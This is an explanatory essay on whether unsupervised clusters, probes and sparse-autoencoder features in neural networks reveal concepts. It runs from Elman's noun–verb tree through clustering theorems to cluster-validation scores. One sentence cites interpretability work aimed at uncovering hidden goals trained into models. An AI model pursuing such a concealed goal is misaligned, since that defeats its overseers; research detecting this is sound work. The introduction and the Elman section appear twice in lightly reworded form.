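# Whether learned representations are interpretable, and what unsupervised clusters show about a model's concepts

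## Representations, clusters and concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a word or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, which is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. Engineers choose the architecture and the training task, but nobody chooses what the individual numbers stand for, and reading them one at a time rarely helps. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, therefore often give large collections of these vectors to an algorithm that uses no labels. The algorithm sorts them into groups, called *clusters*, or splits them into recurring directions, called *features*. The results often look sensible. For example, a cluster may contain only verbs or only pictures of dogs. People disagree about when such a result shows that the network has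 the concept of a verb or a dog.

### Elman's nouns and verbs

In an early and much-cited study, *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words ("woman smash plate", "cat move") from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. He coded each word as a string of 31 bits with a different single bit turned on, so "cat" was exactly as far from "dog" as from "smash", and the code carried no information about grammar or meaning. The sentences were joined into one stream of 27,354 words. The network was trained to predict the next word from the current one and a copy of the previous state of its hidden layer, which had 150 units. Feeding this state back in makes a network *recurrent*.

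A network can learn how often each word follows in such a stream, but it can't predict the exact next word, since several verbs can follow "woman". After six passes through the stream, the network's outputs had come close to those frequencies. The mean cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

Elman then froze the network, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden vector for every word occurrence. He averaged the vectors for each word and ran a hierarchical clustering on the 29 averages. The top split in the tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided by whether they take a direct object always, sometimes or never. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, then into humans, animals, food and breakable things.

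A footnote in the paper records a concern raised by Tony Plate. The hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of one kind follow similar words, so averaging over contexts could make those nouns cluster together even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the individual occurrences without averaging. The numerical results gave the same upper tree, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. I think this answers the concern only in part, because occurrences of one word share the same input bits, which could make them cluster without any learning, and higher up the tree most clustering rules pool the contexts again. Elman did not report the direct control, which would be the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network.

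## Representations, clusters and concepts

A neural network turns an input, such as a word or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, which is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. Engineers choose the architecture and the training task, but nobody chooses what the individual numbers stand for, and reading them one at a time rarely helps. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, therefore often run an algorithm on large collections of these vectors without giving it labels. The algorithm sorts the vectors into groups, called *clusters*, or splits them into recurring directions, called *features*. The results often look sensible, and a cluster may hold only verbs or only pictures of dogs. People disagree about when such results show that the network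 has the concept of a verb or a dog.

### Elman's nouns and verbs

For *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words ("woman smash plate", "cat move") from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. He gave each word a string of 31 bits with a single bit turned on, so "cat" was exactly as far from "dog" as from "smash", and the code contained no information about grammar or meaning. He joined the sentences into one stream of 27,354 words. The network had to predict the next word from the current one and a copy of its own previous internal state, a hidden layer of 150 units. A network that reuses its previous state in this way is called *recurrent*.

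A network can't predict every word exactly in such a stream, since several verbs can follow "woman", but it can learn how often each word comes next. After six passes through the stream, the network's outputs were close to those frequencies, with a mean cosine of 0.916 between the two, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

Elman then froze the network, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden vector for every word occurrence. He averaged the vectors for each word and hierarchically clustered the 29 averages. The top split in the tree separated verbs from nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never take a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and below that into humans, animals, food and breakable things.

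In a footnote, Elman reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging over contexts could group similar nouns even in a network that had learned nothing. This is because the hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of one kind follow similar words. Elman therefore also clustered all the individual occurrences without averaging. The upper tree was the same, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This only partly addresses the concern. Occurrences of one word share the same input bits, which could group them without any learning, and most clustering rules pool the contexts again higher up the tree. The direct control would be to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, which Elman did not report doing.

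In another test, Elman replaced "man" everywhere with a new word, "zog", and passed 10,000 fresh sentences through the frozen network. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. Because the network was no longer learning, the new word's position must have come largely from the words before it. The network identifies nouns by where they occur, and Elman cautioned that "the content of the categories is not known to the network".

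Such an analysis can also reveal information other than word classes. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar. When they clustered the hidden vectors, they found information about the whole path taken through the grammar so far, which is useful for prediction but has no everyday name.

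### Sorting vectors into groups

Two numbers per word are enough to show how the tools work. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use a toy example in which "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8). We can add two more words with invented vectors, "cats" at (1.8, −0.1) and "sleep" at (0.4, 1.6). The distance from "dogs" to "cats" is about 0.28, and from "dogs" to "jump" about 2.5.

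*K-means* divides vectors into K groups, where the researcher picks K. It starts from K provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors (the *centroid*), and repeats until nothing changes. Suppose K is 2 and the starting centres happen to be "dogs" and "cats". In the first round "jump" and "sleep" both lie closer to "cats" and join it. The centroid of those three moves to about (0.93, 1.1), which leaves "cats" closer to "dogs", so in the next round "cats" switches sides. After that the groups are stable, with centroids (1.9, −0.2) and (0.5, 1.7). Each step lowers, or at least never raises, the total squared distance

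$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{x \in C_k}\|x-\mu_k\|^2,$$

where $C_k$ is a group and $\mu_k$ its centroid. The procedure can stop at a solution that is not the best one, and a different start can give different groups. It will also normally return K groups for any K, including on data with no groups in it.

*Hierarchical clustering* needs no K at the outset. Every vector begins as its own group, the algorithm merges the two closest groups, and it goes on merging until one is left. The record of merges is a tree like Elman's. "Closest" needs a definition once groups have several members. Ward's rule, a common choice, merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance above, and for groups A and B with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members that cost is

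$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2.$$

In the toy example's tree, "dogs" and "cats" merge at a height of 0.04, "jump" and "sleep" also merge at 0.04, and the two pairs merge at about 5.6. This large gap suggests that there are two groups. Real trees seldom have such a clear gap, so the researcher has to decide where to cut.

### Splitting vectors into parts

Both of those methods produce a *partition*, in which each vector belongs to exactly one group. But a representation may hold several things at once. McCoy and colleagues build their toy example to illustrate this: the vector for the phrase "dogs jump" is the sum of the vectors for its two words, (2.6, 1.5). K-means would file that vector with the nouns, whose centroid is slightly nearer, and the group label would give no sign of the jumping. A *decomposition* instead writes the vector as a sum, so much of one direction plus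 so much of another. (Plain sums have their own blind spot. As McCoy and colleagues point out, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" add up to the same vector.)

The decomposition tool that dominates current work is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a small second network trained on the representations of the first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, lay out the standard version. An encoder takes a representation $h$ and produces a long list of coefficients $z$, usually several times longer than $h$. A decoder multiplies each coefficient by a learned direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both halves to reduce

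$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, with $\lambda$, which the researcher sets, deciding how hard. Counting the non-zero coefficients would be the more obvious penalty, but a count has zero slope almost everywhere and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. Researchers also usually hold each direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could shrink all its coefficients and lengthen the directions to compensate, and the penalty would fall with no gain in sparsity.

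Given directions for "dogs" and "jump", an SAE can represent the vector (2.6, 1.5) as about 2.0 of the first and 1.9 of the second, with a penalty of 3.9λ. A dictionary with a dedicated direction for "dogs jump" could represent the same vector with a penalty of only 3.0λ. Which dictionary training produces depends on how common the phrase is and how many spare directions there are. The loss has no term for meaning, so somebody has to look at the inputs on which a feature's coefficient is large to find out what the feature might stand for.

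Much of the appeal of SAEs comes from the *superposition* hypothesis that a network stores more features than its representation has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, illustrate how this could work. If only one is active, at strength 1, measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, and a cut-off at zero removes this interference. If two are active at strength 1, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active at a time, which is also the assumption behind the sparsity penalty. Superposition would also explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because other mechanisms can produce such mixed units and because SAE-type methods can return interpretable features where there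 is no superposition.

Unlike clustering, a *probe* uses labels. It is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a category from the representation. In the toy example, a probe that subtracts the second number from the first and labels any positive result a noun gets all four words right. An accurate probe shows that the representation contains the information, but that information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also rely on something correlated with the category, as word frequency is with part of speech. As a precaution, researchers usually train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

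### Presence, recognition and use

A tidy cluster raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the grouping is in the representation or whether the algorithm, the averaging or the choice of K created it. The second is whether it matches something people recognise. The third is whether the model uses it, so that changing the grouping would change what the model does.

Suppose a network that has learned to tell dogs from cats is given a set of photographs, half from a phone and half from an old compact camera, with dogs and cats equally common in each half. K-means with K = 2 separates the photographs by camera from every starting point, so the grouping is in the representation. The clusters agree with the labels "dog" and "cat" only at chance, and a person looking through them sees no pattern until someone checks the files' metadata. If shifting the vectors from one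 camera's centroid towards the other's leaves the network's answers unchanged, there is no sign that the network uses the camera for this task, although its representation encodes which camera took each photograph.

The problem is more worrying with a different folder, in which nearly all the dog photos came from the phone. The same two clusters then match "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, even though the network hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the agreement score would report that the network sorts by species.

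The folder is invented, but real vision networks show a similar effect. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that camera model and JPEG compression, as well as the picture's content, influence which images widely used vision networks represent as similar.

Elman's tree gives stronger evidence of recognition than of presence or use, because nouns and verbs are very familiar categories. The distinction between them is probably present in the hidden layer, subject to the missing control. It probably also plays a part in prediction, since the output layer reads directly from the hidden layer. But Elman did not test this by moving a noun's vector into the verb region to see whether the predictions changed to match. Even the recognition is less exact than it looks, because two different names fit the words in one branch of the tree.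 Elman described the branch as large animals, but his sentence generator had listed dragons and monsters as aggressors, a class of nouns that come before verbs like "smash" and "eat".

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, distinguishes a concept's *extension*, the set of things that fall under it, from its *meaning*, which includes what follows from it (a cat is an animal, and usually has fur and four legs). A cluster supplies only examples, which make up at most part of an extension, and many meanings can fit the same examples. Räz describes a network that classifies scenes such as hangars and airfields and has a unit that responds to aeroplanes. He suggests that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane, and the two would be hard to tell apart in ordinary photographs.

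The definitions of "concept" and "feature" therefore matter. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts with no natural human description. They reserve "feature" for a structure that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Much of the SAE literature uses "feature" more loosely, for any direction in the dictionary. The looser usage has the advantage of leaving causal relevance open until someone tests it with an intervention.

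Researchers accordingly differ in what they hope these methods can do. One camp, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability, wants to reverse-engineer networks completely and expects good unsupervised methods to find the units that a model computes with. The pragmatic camp cares more about whether a method helps with a concrete task, such as uncovering a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model, and accepts useful descriptions that may not match those units. Barez and colleagues are closer to the pragmatic camp, advising researchers to treat the features of an SAE as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". Sceptics doubt that a good score justifies even that claim, since a feature can have a coherent description and still play no part in what the model does. Räz, a fairly hopeful sceptic, accepts that networks learn non-trivial relations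 between concepts. He thinks that combining several methods and testing them on synthetic images, where the experimenter controls what varies, could help distinguish the concept of a plane from that of a shiny tube.

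## What theory says an unsupervised method can recover

K-means can find stable clusters in data that contains no separate groups. Suppose points are scattered evenly over a square with sides of length 1, so that they are equally dense everywhere. With K = 4, k-means typically settles on the four quarters of the square. Every point is then nearest to the centre of its own quarter, so further rounds change nothing, and a centre that starts slightly out of place moves back within a few rounds. The average squared distance from a point to its centre falls from 1/6 with one cluster to 1/24 with four, so the four clusters account for 75% of the spread.

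A stable result and a large drop in squared distance are therefore weak evidence that the data contains groups. More points or a better optimiser wouldn't strengthen that evidence. Several theorems describe similar limits that remain even with unlimited data.

### Kleinberg's theorem

K-means favours groups whose members lie close to their mean, and other methods build in other ideas of what a group is. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked whether any method could meet a few general conditions. He considered functions that take the distance between every two points and return a partition, and he proposed three properties:

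- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible partition of the points, some set of distances makes the function return it.
- *Consistency*: if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the function returns the same groups as before.

No function has all three properties. Suppose one did, and we used it to group the words "dogs", "cats", "jump" and "sleep". By richness, some set of distances makes it put all four words in one group, say when every pair is 2 apart. Some other set makes it return two pairs, say when "dogs" and "cats" are 1 apart, "jump" and "sleep" are 1 apart, and all other distances are 8. If we divide this second set by 10, the function still returns two pairs, by scale invariance. But the distances are now 0.1 and 0.8,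 all smaller than 2, so we could also have reached them from the first set by shrinking distances inside the single group. By consistency the function must then return one group, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for other distances, because we can always divide by a large enough number.

Any two of the properties can hold together, so a method needs to give up only one. K-means with a fixed K gives up richness, because a method that always returns four groups can never return five. Cutting a tree at a fixed distance gives up scale invariance. Weakening the properties can also be enough. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) reports that suitable functions exist if groups may split under the consistency transformation and the function need not be able to return the partition in which every point is alone. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap $k$-Means Versus Clustering Axioms*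 (2022) recounts another reply, which is to place the conditions on a measure of how good a clustering is instead of on the function that picks one.

Consistency is the easiest of the three to doubt. In the proof, shrinking the distances created two tight pairs inside the single group, but consistency requires the function to keep returning one group. A tree can show the large group and the two pairs at once. *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* (Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues, 2026) proves that versions of the three properties for trees are compatible. Uncountably many methods satisfy them, though Ward's rule does not, even in a version that can merge more than two groups at a time. Some of the methods that qualify produce trees that conflict with each other, but they all agree on groups that are sufficiently well separated.

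Kleinberg's theorem does not make all clustering arbitrary, though people sometimes cite it that way. If the verbs in a representation lie very far from the nouns, any reasonable method should separate the two. When groups lie closer together, the clusters found depend partly on the method.

### Independent factors

A representation is *disentangled* if each factor that can vary separately, such as an object's pose or the lighting in a photograph, has its own coordinates. Many researchers hoped that a network could learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled images by looking for coordinates that vary independently. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that independence alone is not enough to learn such a representation.

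The simplest case has two factors. Imagine pictures of grey discs whose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently around the average disc, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad v=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A disc with a high $u$ is large and bright, and a disc with a high $v$ is small and bright. Both $u$ and $v$ have variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is zero, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are independent. So one program could sample size and brightness independently, and another could sample $u$ and $v$ independently and compute size and brightness from them. Both programs would produce the same distribution of discs.

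A method given only the discs can't determine which program made them. If it assigns size and brightness one coordinate each, then raising $u$ by 1 raises both coordinates by about 0.71, so the representation is entangled with respect to the second program. Almost any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees. Most people would say size and brightness are the real factors, but they know this from experience with objects, and the pictures don't contain that information.

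The general theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions can mix these factors so that every new factor depends on every old one, while the distribution stays the same. For factors that aren't Gaussian, one can construct such a function by transforming each factor to be Gaussian, rotating the results, and applying the inverse transformations.

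The general result depends on this bending. If the factors can only combine linearly, and at most one of them is Gaussian, a theorem by Comon (1994) guarantees that looking for independence will recover them, apart from their order, sign and scale. In the evenly filled square, for example, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes it a diamond. A point near the left or right corner of the diamond must be at a middling height, so the new coordinates are no longer independent. A method that assumes linearity can therefore recover the square's two factors, even though the square has no clusters.

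Real images and networks might also happen to favour the natural factors, and Locatello and colleagues ran a large experiment to test this. They compared six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers (ten in this study) and rebuilds the image from them. Each variant added a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known true factors, using six penalty strengths for each variant and 50 random seeds.

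*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. A good random seed with poor settings could easily beat a bad seed with the best settings. Settings that had worked on another set of images beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time, and statistics computed without labels were largely uncorrelated with the scores. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no way to identify them without labels. The study used small networks and mostly artificial images, so its percentages may not carry over to language models. However, the same selection problem arises wherever repeated runs differ and only labels can show which run is better.

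### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity where these methods relied on independence. The underlying model, which mathematicians studied under the name of *dictionary learning* long before SAEs, is

$$x=Dz,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions in the dictionary and the code $z$ has at most $s$ non-zero coefficients.

Sparsity helps because it rules out rotated axes. If only one feature is active at a time, the data lie on a few lines through the origin, and each line is the direction of one feature. With rotated axes, describing a point would take two coefficients instead of one. If two features are active at a time, the data lie on planes, and the feature directions are the lines where these planes cross. For example, photographs of dogs on grass lie on one plane and photographs of dogs on sofas lie on another, and the two planes meet along the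 direction for dogs.

One condition for recovering features is that their directions not be too interchangeable. Theorists measure this by the *spark* of a dictionary, the size of its smallest set of directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than $2s$, no vector has two different codes with at most $s$ active features. Subtracting one such code from the other would leave a sum of at most $2s$ directions, with nonzero weights, that equals zero, which is impossible when the spark is that large. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have a spark of 3, so codes with one active feature are unique, but codes with up to two may not be if coefficients can be negative, because the first two directions add up to minus the third.

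The data must also contain enough combinations of features. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a version of a 2006 theorem by Aharon and colleagues that assumes every combination of $s$ features can occur, with strengths that vary continuously. If this holds and the spark is above $2s$, any two dictionaries that fit the same data contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. Neither difference matters much. A feature's position in the list, for example, is arbitrary.

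It is hard to know how far these conditions apply to real SAEs. In a dictionary of 4,096 random directions for 768-dimensional representations, any 768 directions would almost certainly be linearly independent. The spark would then be 769, far more than the 80 required when 40 features are active at a time. Nobody can practically check the spark of a learned dictionary, because computing it is NP-hard, as *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) notes. There are also about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 40 features out of 4,096, and no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of these combinations.

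Moreover, the spark condition assumes perfect reconstruction, and SAEs always leave some error. Two directions that are nearly the same are still linearly independent, but a little error makes them impossible to tell apart. A sturdier condition limits the *mutual coherence* $\mu$, which is the largest overlap between any two directions, measured as the absolute value of their cosine. Codes are unique if

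$$(2s-1)\,\mu<1.$$

With 40 active features, the textbook guarantee requires that no two directions overlap by more than about 0.013. But with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.033 or more, by a standard result called the Welch bound. The guarantee therefore covers at most 15 active features, so it can't cover an SAE of this size. This doesn't show that the larger code is ambiguous, because the coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary.

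### Features that occur together

Even a perfect dictionary learner can't separate two features that always occur together. Suppose every dog in a collection of photographs wears a red collar, and red collars appear nowhere else. If the two features also keep the same relative strength, the data contain only multiples of one direction, the sum of "dog" and "collar". A dictionary with this single direction fits the data as well as one with two, and more sparsely. If their strengths vary separately, the data fill out a plane, but any two different directions in that plane can reproduce the photographs, so the dictionary can again be rotated without fitting worse. A single photograph of a dog without a collar would help in principle, but in practice the collection needs enough of them to affect the training loss.

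A subtler problem arises when one feature implies another but not vice versa, as "labrador" implies "dog". Suppose a network adds a "labrador" direction to its "dog" direction whenever the input contains a labrador. As with "dogs jump", an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using a single direction for the sum. The SAE's "dog" feature then doesn't activate on labradors, even though the network represents them as dogs.

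*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives this from a general condition that any optimal dictionary must meet. An optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that is active only when another is active, unless the two have the same direction. Dorrell checked pairs among about 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model. He found no violations in 14 million pairs on the kind of text used in training, but did find some on French, German and computer code. The absence of parent and child features in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy, since the training objective would have removed those features anyway.

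This also shows a weakness in the uniqueness theorems, which assume that the data are sparse sums of features that combine freely. If a network organises its features differently, the SAE objective may still have a well-defined best answer, but that answer partly reflects the objective rather than the network.

### Where the theory of SAEs stands

Squires and Ravikumar offer a common way to derive such results. They list the transformations of the features that fit our assumptions about the features, and those that fit our assumptions about how features combine. If a transformation is on both lists, no amount of data can remove the ambiguity. For independent Gaussian factors that combine linearly, all rotations are on both lists. Ruling out Gaussian factors removes the troublesome rotations, and so does assuming strict sparsity together with the spark condition. Squires and Ravikumar point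 out that the usual SAE model has no spark condition, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it, although one can check afterwards whether a dictionary meets the condition.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, try to close this gap by changing the SAE. They ask whether two separate training runs with unlimited data must give nearly the same directions and nearly the same codes, rather than whether the features are the true ones, which can't be checked in a language model. They prove that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders to activate different features on the same inputs, so it isn't enough for the directions to be stable.

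Their positive theorem has four main requirements. First, the reconstruction error must be low. Second, combinations of directions must roughly preserve length, so that a large code doesn't produce a tiny vector. This only has to hold for combinations that occur in the data, which avoids checking $10^{96}$ cases. Third, no feature may be on for every input, and no two may always occur together. Fourth, the strengths of active features must vary enough. When the theorem's requirements are met, the differences between two runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

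Nelson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the sizes used above (4,096 directions, 768 dimensions, 40 active features). They paired up the directions from separate runs of a standard SAE and found an average cosine of 0.81. For the same input, the features active in both runs made up 0.40 of all features active in either run, or roughly 23 of each run's 40. Allowing negative coefficients raised the two figures to 0.87 and 0.63. Their most elaborate version had a more powerful encoder, which should have brought it closest to meeting the theorem's requirements. It had the lowest reconstruction error and was almost perfectly stable on artificial data, but it scored only 0.80 and 0.38 on Pythia-160M.

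They attribute this mainly to training that fails to find the best solution. That is plausible, since a unique optimum doesn't help if training stops somewhere else. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's representations are not sums of a few directions from a fixed list, in which case there might be no unique dictionary to find. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why a partition runs out of groups

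If the features in a representation combine freely, dictionaries have a large advantage over clusters. When $m$ features can each be present or absent independently, they can form $2^m$ combinations. A dictionary needs ten directions to represent ten features, but clustering needs up to 1,024 clusters to keep every combination separate. With twenty features it needs more than a million, and most of those clusters would be empty in a dataset of ordinary size.

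With fewer groups, k-means misses some distinctions. Suppose all ten features are present half the time and have equally large, perpendicular effects on the vector. The best solution with two groups splits on one feature and leaves the other nine mixed within each group. Nothing in the data favours any of the ten, so different starting points can give different splits, each reflecting a real feature. Four groups that split on two of the features account for only 20% of the spread, compared with 75% for the square, which had no groups.

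A tree of clusters still needs a separate branch for each combination of features. If it splits first on whether a word is plural and then on whether it is capitalised, the second distinction appears twice, once in each branch. The tenth feature would appear in 512 branches, and nothing in the tree would mark these as the same distinction.

The 1,024 groups are an upper limit, and many representations will need fewer because some combinations never occur. Elman's categories were mostly nested (humans are animate, and animate things are nouns), and a tree works best for nested categories. Partitions also suit categories that exclude each other, such as species. Enlarging a dictionary can undo the advantage of splitting vectors into parts, because the dictionary can become something like a partition. Dorrell shows that an SAE with enough spare directions has an optimal solution that activates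 at most one direction per input, since using one direction for a whole combination lowers the sparsity penalty.

### What uniqueness would prove

If two runs return different dictionaries that fit equally well, they can't both be the one true list of parts that a network computes with. This is why Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for claiming that a dictionary is that list.

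Recovering a feature would not show that people recognise it or that the network uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls for separate tests of these claims. In the example of the two cameras, a direction for "taken with the phone" could meet every condition for uniqueness. It could occur with dogs and with cats, indoors and outdoors, at varying strengths, and overlap little with other directions. Every run would then find it, even if it meant nothing to anyone looking at the photographs. No run would separate the dog from its red collar, though anyone could name both.

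## How clusters are compared with labelled categories

To check whether clusters match categories people recognise, researchers usually take inputs that people have already sorted and measure how closely the clusters agree with those categories. Elman did this by eye for 29 words. With thousands of inputs, researchers use a score, but the common scores can differ widely for the same clusters.

For example, a dataset might contain 100 photographs, with 25 each of cats indoors, cats outdoors, dogs indoors and dogs outdoors. The only labels are "cat" and "dog". One method makes two clusters, one of indoor photographs and one of outdoor photographs. Another makes four clusters, one for each combination. A useless method puts every photograph in its own cluster.

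All the scores below start from a table of counts, with a row for each cluster and a column for each label. These are the tables for the two clusters and the four clusters:

| Cluster | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 25 | 25 |
| Outdoors | 25 | 25 |

| Cluster | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 25 | 0 |
| Cats outdoors | 25 | 0 |
| Dogs indoors | 0 | 25 |
| Dogs outdoors | 0 | 25 |

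We chose the names in the left-hand columns because the algorithm only numbers its clusters. Let $n_{kc}$ be the number of photographs in cluster $k$ with label $c$, $a_k$ the size of cluster $k$, $b_c$ the number of photographs with label $c$, and $N$ the total number of photographs.

### Purity and matched accuracy

*Purity* is the share of inputs that have the most common label in their cluster:

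$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_c n_{kc}.$$

The clusters by setting have a purity of 0.5, and the four clusters have a purity of 1. The 100 single-photo clusters also have a purity of 1, although they don't group any photos together.

Splitting a cluster can never lower purity, so purity tends to rise with K even when the clusters are unrelated to the labels. Dividing the photographs at random into 25 groups of four gives an expected purity of about 0.68, and dividing them into 50 random pairs gives about 0.75. Tiffeau-Mayer (2026) proves in *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-Off* that purity also can't fall below the share of the largest category. In a collection of 95 cats and five dogs, a single cluster containing everything has a purity of 0.95. Purity is therefore hard to interpret without K and the size of the largest category.

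*Matched accuracy* removes the reward for extra clusters by pairing each label with a different cluster and counting everything outside the paired clusters as an error:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\max_m\sum_c n_{m(c),c},$$

where $m$ is the pairing. Fränti (2026), in *How to evaluate clustering with ground truth?*, describes the usual procedure, which finds the best pairing with a method called the Hungarian algorithm and adds empty dummy clusters if the numbers don't match. The single-photo clusters now score 0.02. But the four clusters score only 0.5, because just one cat cluster and one dog cluster can have a partner. The clusters by setting also score 0.5, even though they mix the species evenly. Matched accuracy makes sense when the clusters ought to reproduce the categories exactly, and it is harsh on a method that finds something finer.

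### Shared information

*Mutual information* measures how much we learn about a photograph's label from its cluster. Without the cluster, "cat" and "dog" are equally likely, which amounts to one bit of uncertainty. The information that the cluster provides is

$$I=\sum_{k,c}\frac{n_{kc}}{N}\log_2\frac{N\,n_{kc}}{a_k b_c},$$

where empty cells add nothing. For the clusters by setting, the fraction inside the logarithm is always 100 × 25 / (50 × 50) = 1, so $I$ is 0. For the four clusters it is 2 in every occupied cell, so $I$ is one bit, the most it can be.

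The single-photo clusters also provide one bit. Even random groups provide about 0.21 bits on average in groups of four and 0.49 in pairs. Dom (2013), in *An Information-Theoretic External Cluster-Validity Measure*, first released in 2002, therefore considers raw mutual information unfit for comparing clusterings with different numbers of clusters. When the number of clusters is fixed, the problem is usually minor.

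*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) divides by the average uncertainty, or entropy, of the two groupings:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I}{\tfrac12\,(H_{\text{clusters}}+H_{\text{labels}})},\qquad H_{\text{clusters}}=-\sum_k\frac{a_k}{N}\log_2\frac{a_k}{N}.$$

Four equal clusters have an entropy of 2 bits, so their NMI is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The 100 single-photo clusters have an entropy of 6.64 bits and an NMI of 0.26, which is still high for a clustering that puts no two photos together. Some researchers divide by the square root of the product of the entropies instead, which gives 0.71 and 0.39. Others divide by the larger entropy, which gives 0.50 and 0.15. Published NMI values are comparable only if they use the same formula.

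*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) subtracts what chance would produce. Suppose we shuffle the labels among the photographs, keeping the sizes of all clusters and categories the same, and average the mutual information over all possible shuffles. If this average is $E[I]$, then

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{\tfrac12\,(H_{\text{clusters}}+H_{\text{labels}})-E[I]}.$$

A cluster with one photograph has only one label however we shuffle the labels, so the expected information for the single-photo clusters is the full bit and their AMI is 0. For the four clusters, the expected information is only about 0.02 bits, and the AMI is 0.66. The clusters by setting have an AMI just below zero because they share slightly less information with the labels than a random split would on average.

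### Counting pairs

Another measure, the *Rand index*, is the share of pairs of photographs that are either together in both groupings or apart in both. It can be high even for poor clusters, because with many groups most pairs are apart in both groupings. Evenly sized random clusters would agree with five equal categories on about 50% of pairs if there were two clusters, and on about 76% if there were fifteen.

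The direction of this bias depends on the sizes of the labelled categories. *Ground Truth Bias in External Cluster Validity Indices* (Lei, Bezdek and colleagues, 2016) compared random groupings of 100,000 objects with five categories. As the number of clusters increased, the Rand index rose if the categories were about equal in size, but fell if one category held 80% of the objects.

The *adjusted Rand index* (ARI) corrects for chance. *CALLIOPE* (2026), a paper on analysing AI use privately, states the usual chance model, which is to permute the cluster labels at random while keeping the cluster sizes fixed. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster, $B$ the number that share a label, and $S$ the number that share both. Then

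$$\text{ARI}=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac12(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{N(N-1)/2}.$$

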